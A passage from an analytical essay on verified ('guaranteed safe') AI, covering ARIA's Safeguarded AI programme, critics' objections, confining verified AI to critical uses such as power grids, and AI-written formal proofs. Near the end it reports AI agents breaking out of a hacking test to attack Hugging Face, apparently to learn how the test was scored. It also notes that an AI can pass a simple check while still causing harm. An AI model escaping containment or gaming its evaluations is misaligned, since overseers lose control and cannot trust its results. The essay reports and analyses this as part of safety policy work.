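|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How the frequency responds to lost power | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A causal model that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | The frequency never falls below 49.5 hertz | People's general impressions of what is safe | Comprehensive rules, written by hand in a formal language |
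| Verifier | A proof that the reserve is large enough | A standard set of tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

They also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a system proved safe over n steps should stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second. The guarantee is then worth at least 99.6 per cent over an hour and about 92 per cent over a day, but practically nothing over a year. (The real chance of staying safe may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm.)

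One proposed remedy is to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing the approval. This helps only if someone also checks the model against recent events each time, because repeating the same proof from the same assumptions does not reduce the risk.

### What critics doubt

Critics of guaranteed safe AI, some of whom admire formal methods and have worked on them, complain that its advocates switch between two kinds of AI when arguing for it. Advocates cite grids and aircraft to show that the approach is feasible, but they cite AI that might manipulate people or copy itself to other computers to show that it is urgent. Nobody knows how to write a trustworthy model of human psychology, so the guarantee would not cover the greatest dangers.

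Advocates reply that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model may reliably predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving a precise figure. People can likewise be modelled as free to do anything within a certain range, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe whatever they do within it. This works for a pedestrian near a driverless car, who may walk in any direction but cannot run at 60 km/h. It works much less well for someone talking to a persuasive AI. If the model allows every possible reaction, almost no sentence can be proved harmless, and someone has to justify ruling any reaction out.

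The two sides also disagree about machines that make DNA to order. Critics say that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would mean simulating a whole human body. Advocates answer that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and to reject the order if one could. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies. If the biology is right, the example shows that a cautious rule can be much easier to check than the full question.

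Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues give a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI could reliably carry out an elaborate plan against humanity only if the world were predictable, in which case people should be able to model it too. This is less convincing than the rest of their case, because a guarantee has to cover every workable plan and an attacker needs only one.

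Monitoring a system that comes with a guarantee is still useful, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a runtime monitor can show when that model no longer fits reality. The advocates have a better argument here than the critics, who question the need for monitoring.

The hardest criticism to answer is that nobody has shown the whole approach working. The critics want a demonstration, and more papers will not persuade them.

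### How ARIA's programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to provide that demonstration with a £59 million programme that began in 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the plan. Powerful AI would help experts write world models and specifications, train a controller for one job, and search for a proof that the controller was safe. This "gatekeeper" process would allow the controller into service only if the proof passed.

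Dalrymple's political aim went much further than confining verified AI to critical uses. He hoped for a worldwide consensus that people should use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees, until the world had adequate defences against rogue AI. Based on a simplified game-theory model, he thought the main players might keep to this restriction if it lasted less than 15 years and if safeguarded AI meanwhile delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI.

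He also took seriously the objection that nobody would use verified AI because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. He planned to answer it with a working product that some organization kept in everyday use.

ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Ordinary models would probably soon have the skills that ARIA had intended to pay a special team to develop, so ARIA stopped selecting a team and moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

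ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications such as grids, but existing projects continue. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available had proved false. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and rewrote the plan in May 2026. She judges in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

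The change in ARIA's programme is a reasonable response to faster progress, but it leaves a gap in the evidence for confining verified AI to critical uses. A grid operator that chose a verified controller and kept using it would have shown that demand exists. ARIA may still produce such a case, but doing so is no longer the programme's main goal.

### The argument for confinement

Confinement asks for much less than the original gatekeeper plan, because it needs no agreement about AI outside critical uses. The argument for it has three premises:

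- Governments can compel the operators of critical systems to use verified AI.
- Those operators can tolerate high costs.
- Verified AI does not have to beat general-purpose AI anywhere else.

If all three are true, verified AI can survive in its niche however good and cheap other AI becomes.

Compulsion worked on airlines, but a grid operator already manages with human judgement and ordinary software, so it is more like the American reactor owners who kept their analogue equipment. A law against unverified AI might therefore leave the grid with no AI. That would be safe in one sense, but if a verified controller could cut Britain's £3 billion balancing bill by 5 per cent, each year without one would cost £150 million.

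Some buyers may adopt verified AI without being compelled to. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting a type of AI that could coordinate millions of batteries, heat pumps and electric cars. If so, a guarantee would be a selling point. But the claim comes from a project that is developing such guarantees, and the Orange Book also overestimated how much security customers would buy.

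The evidence on cost is also mixed. Airlines can pass the cost of certification on to millions of passengers. A small water company or a rural hospital is probably more like the owner of an old Cessna, who may put off replacing an instrument because the certified one costs too much.

Verified AI may also have few customers to share its development costs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall because developers could reuse specifications and proof tools, whereas they would have to repeat thorough testing for every new system. Each grid would still need its own world model, just as each metro line needs its own data. Suppose the shared tools cost £40 million and each grid's model costs another £10 million. The cost per grid would be £12 million if twenty grids shared the tools, and £30 million if only two did.

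The cases most strongly support the idea that verified AI can survive without becoming dominant outside critical uses. Certified avionics has lasted more than forty years without competing with office software. But it relies on processors designed for other industries, and verified AI would probably rely similarly on general-purpose AI to help write its models and proofs.

### What confinement would leave unchanged

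Certified avionics did not make airlines' office software safer, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Likewise, confining verified AI to critical uses would not by itself change general-purpose AI, because the verification rules would apply to a grid controller but not to a chatbot or coding agent.

Much of the harm that people fear from AI could start with those unregulated systems. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The models may have found the flaws before criminals did, which would have benefited everyone. But PHP is commodity software, and a rule about AI in grid controllers would not have affected the language or the models.

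Supporters of confinement can fairly argue that it was never meant to solve this problem, just as aviation rules were never meant to prevent spreadsheet errors. That argument holds as long as the two tiers stay separate, which AI makes harder.

Earlier certified software had narrow tasks that engineers could specify, but much of what people want from AI is open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could check something simpler, such as whether the chatbot mentions certain drugs, but an AI that is good at passing this check may find ways to pass it and still cause harm.

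A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can require that a car does not hit one. Medical systems are harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a specification in which a diagnostic AI should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, but a verifier could not yet check that goal. A government that required verified AI for diagnosis today would in effect ban AI from diagnosis.

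General-purpose AI can also enter critical work without being installed in any critical system. Software that plays films for passengers cannot fly the aircraft, but a chatbot can answer questions about critical work. A grid engineer, for example, could ask one how much reserve to hold and type the answer into an approved control system. The closest precedent is the pilot's tablet, which gradually took on more tasks. An inspector can spot an unapproved instrument in a panel, but may never learn that an engineer took advice from a chatbot. Confinement would therefore need rules about what advice staff may rely on, as well as what equipment they may use. Such rules are harder to enforce when anyone can download a capable model and run it privately.

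Commodity AI changes much faster than the software in the earlier cases. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, the median leader on that index kept first place for about seven weeks. The NRC took 39 months to review Limerick's new protection system, long enough for about two dozen changes of leader at that rate.

This matters less than it seems for a grid controller, because the physics of electricity does not change and the operator could put a newer AI behind the same verifier without rewriting the specification. It matters more for security, because attackers can use the newest AI against a system that a regulator approved three years ago. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's account of its cybersecurity funding, describes projects that run in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep adjusting their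 ambitions.

Finally, a capable AI system may not stay within its assigned use. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

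Those agents had no critical job, so a policy of verifying AI only for critical uses would not have required anyone to verify them. The policy would need evidence that unverified AI cannot reach critical systems, and the simple precautions that isolate a seat-back film player will not provide it. Without that evidence, even a perfectly verified grid controller could share a network with an intruding AI agent that no rule covers.

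### Could AI-written proofs close the cost gap?

Engineers can also use formal proof, which has a good record, to make critical systems harder to break into. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia reported a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent on tools that other projects could reuse. At 220 working days a year, that is about two lines of code per person per day, even slower than the Darlington inspection.

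The American defence research agency DARPA then used seL4 and other verified components in its HACMS programme. In one trial on a Boeing Little Bird helicopter, professional hackers started with control of the camera software. They could crash that software but could not break out of it or interfere with the flight. The engineers had proved correct the parts that kept the other programs separate, which was much less work than proving every program on board correct.

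Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA, and HACMS has become ARIA's main precedent. But Ammann acknowledges that the effort required for proof has scaled badly with system size, and is counting on AI to change this.

Recent results give some reason for optimism. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether AI models could write programs and prove that they met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, whose built-in prover fills in many of the proof steps, 44 per cent in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. The problems differ between languages, so the percentages are not a precise ranking.

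On an older test, in which a model restores missing proof hints to a Dafny program, the best result rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that the 96 per cent counts every problem that at least one model solved, and that the best single model solved about 89 per cent. Combining results this way is legitimate for proofs, because a company can run several models and keep whatever the checker accepts. It would be misleading for most AI tests, where nobody would know which model was right.

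Proofs about large existing systems are harder. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from seL4 in which two reasoning models recognized the kind of proof but misused a specialized command it required. This is only one theorem, and AI is improving quickly. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) lists two recent specialized systems that proved 33 and 48 per cent of the theorems they tried, and reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do better than specialized systems.

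When an AI fails to find a proof, the project loses time but the software is no less safe, because the checker rejects bad proofs. People may still need months to finish the remaining proofs, as they did on line 14.

Even if proofs were free, certification would still cost money. At Darlington, all the verification cost about as much as six days of the interest that Ontario Hydro paid while it waited for a licence. Faster approval would save more, but it depends on the regulator as well as the proof.

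People also still have to decide what to prove when AI writes the proofs. The benchmark supplied its specifications, whereas the engineers of the 737 MAX and the Roissy shuttle had trouble with the requirements themselves. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. AI can help by finding cases where two versions of a specification give different results, but it cannot settle whether a grid should cut off one district to save the rest, because that is a choice about who bears the risk.

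A system can be approved only if people are willing to act on its proof. A regulator has to know that the proof applies to the system in service, and that the world model suits this particular grid. If AI produces specifications far longer than the Darlington tables, regulators may need as much time as before to review them, even if a checker checks the proof in seconds.

Liability may be the cost that falls least. Suppose a grid fails even though its controller has a valid proof. The people who wrote the world model, those who wrote the specification and the operator could all blame one another. Thales similarly said after the A320 recall that its computer had met Airbus's specification. The proof would narrow the dispute by ruling out some causes, but somebody would still have to pay, and an insurer would charge for that risk however little the proof cost.

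Making software easier to prove correct could matter most outside critical uses. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies that aren't required to use formal methods adopt them only if the methods save a lot of time. If AI makes proof fast enough, the makers of ordinary firewalls, web servers and phone software might choose to use it. ARIA plans to release its tools as open source and hopes that AI companies will also train their models on them, since a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests.
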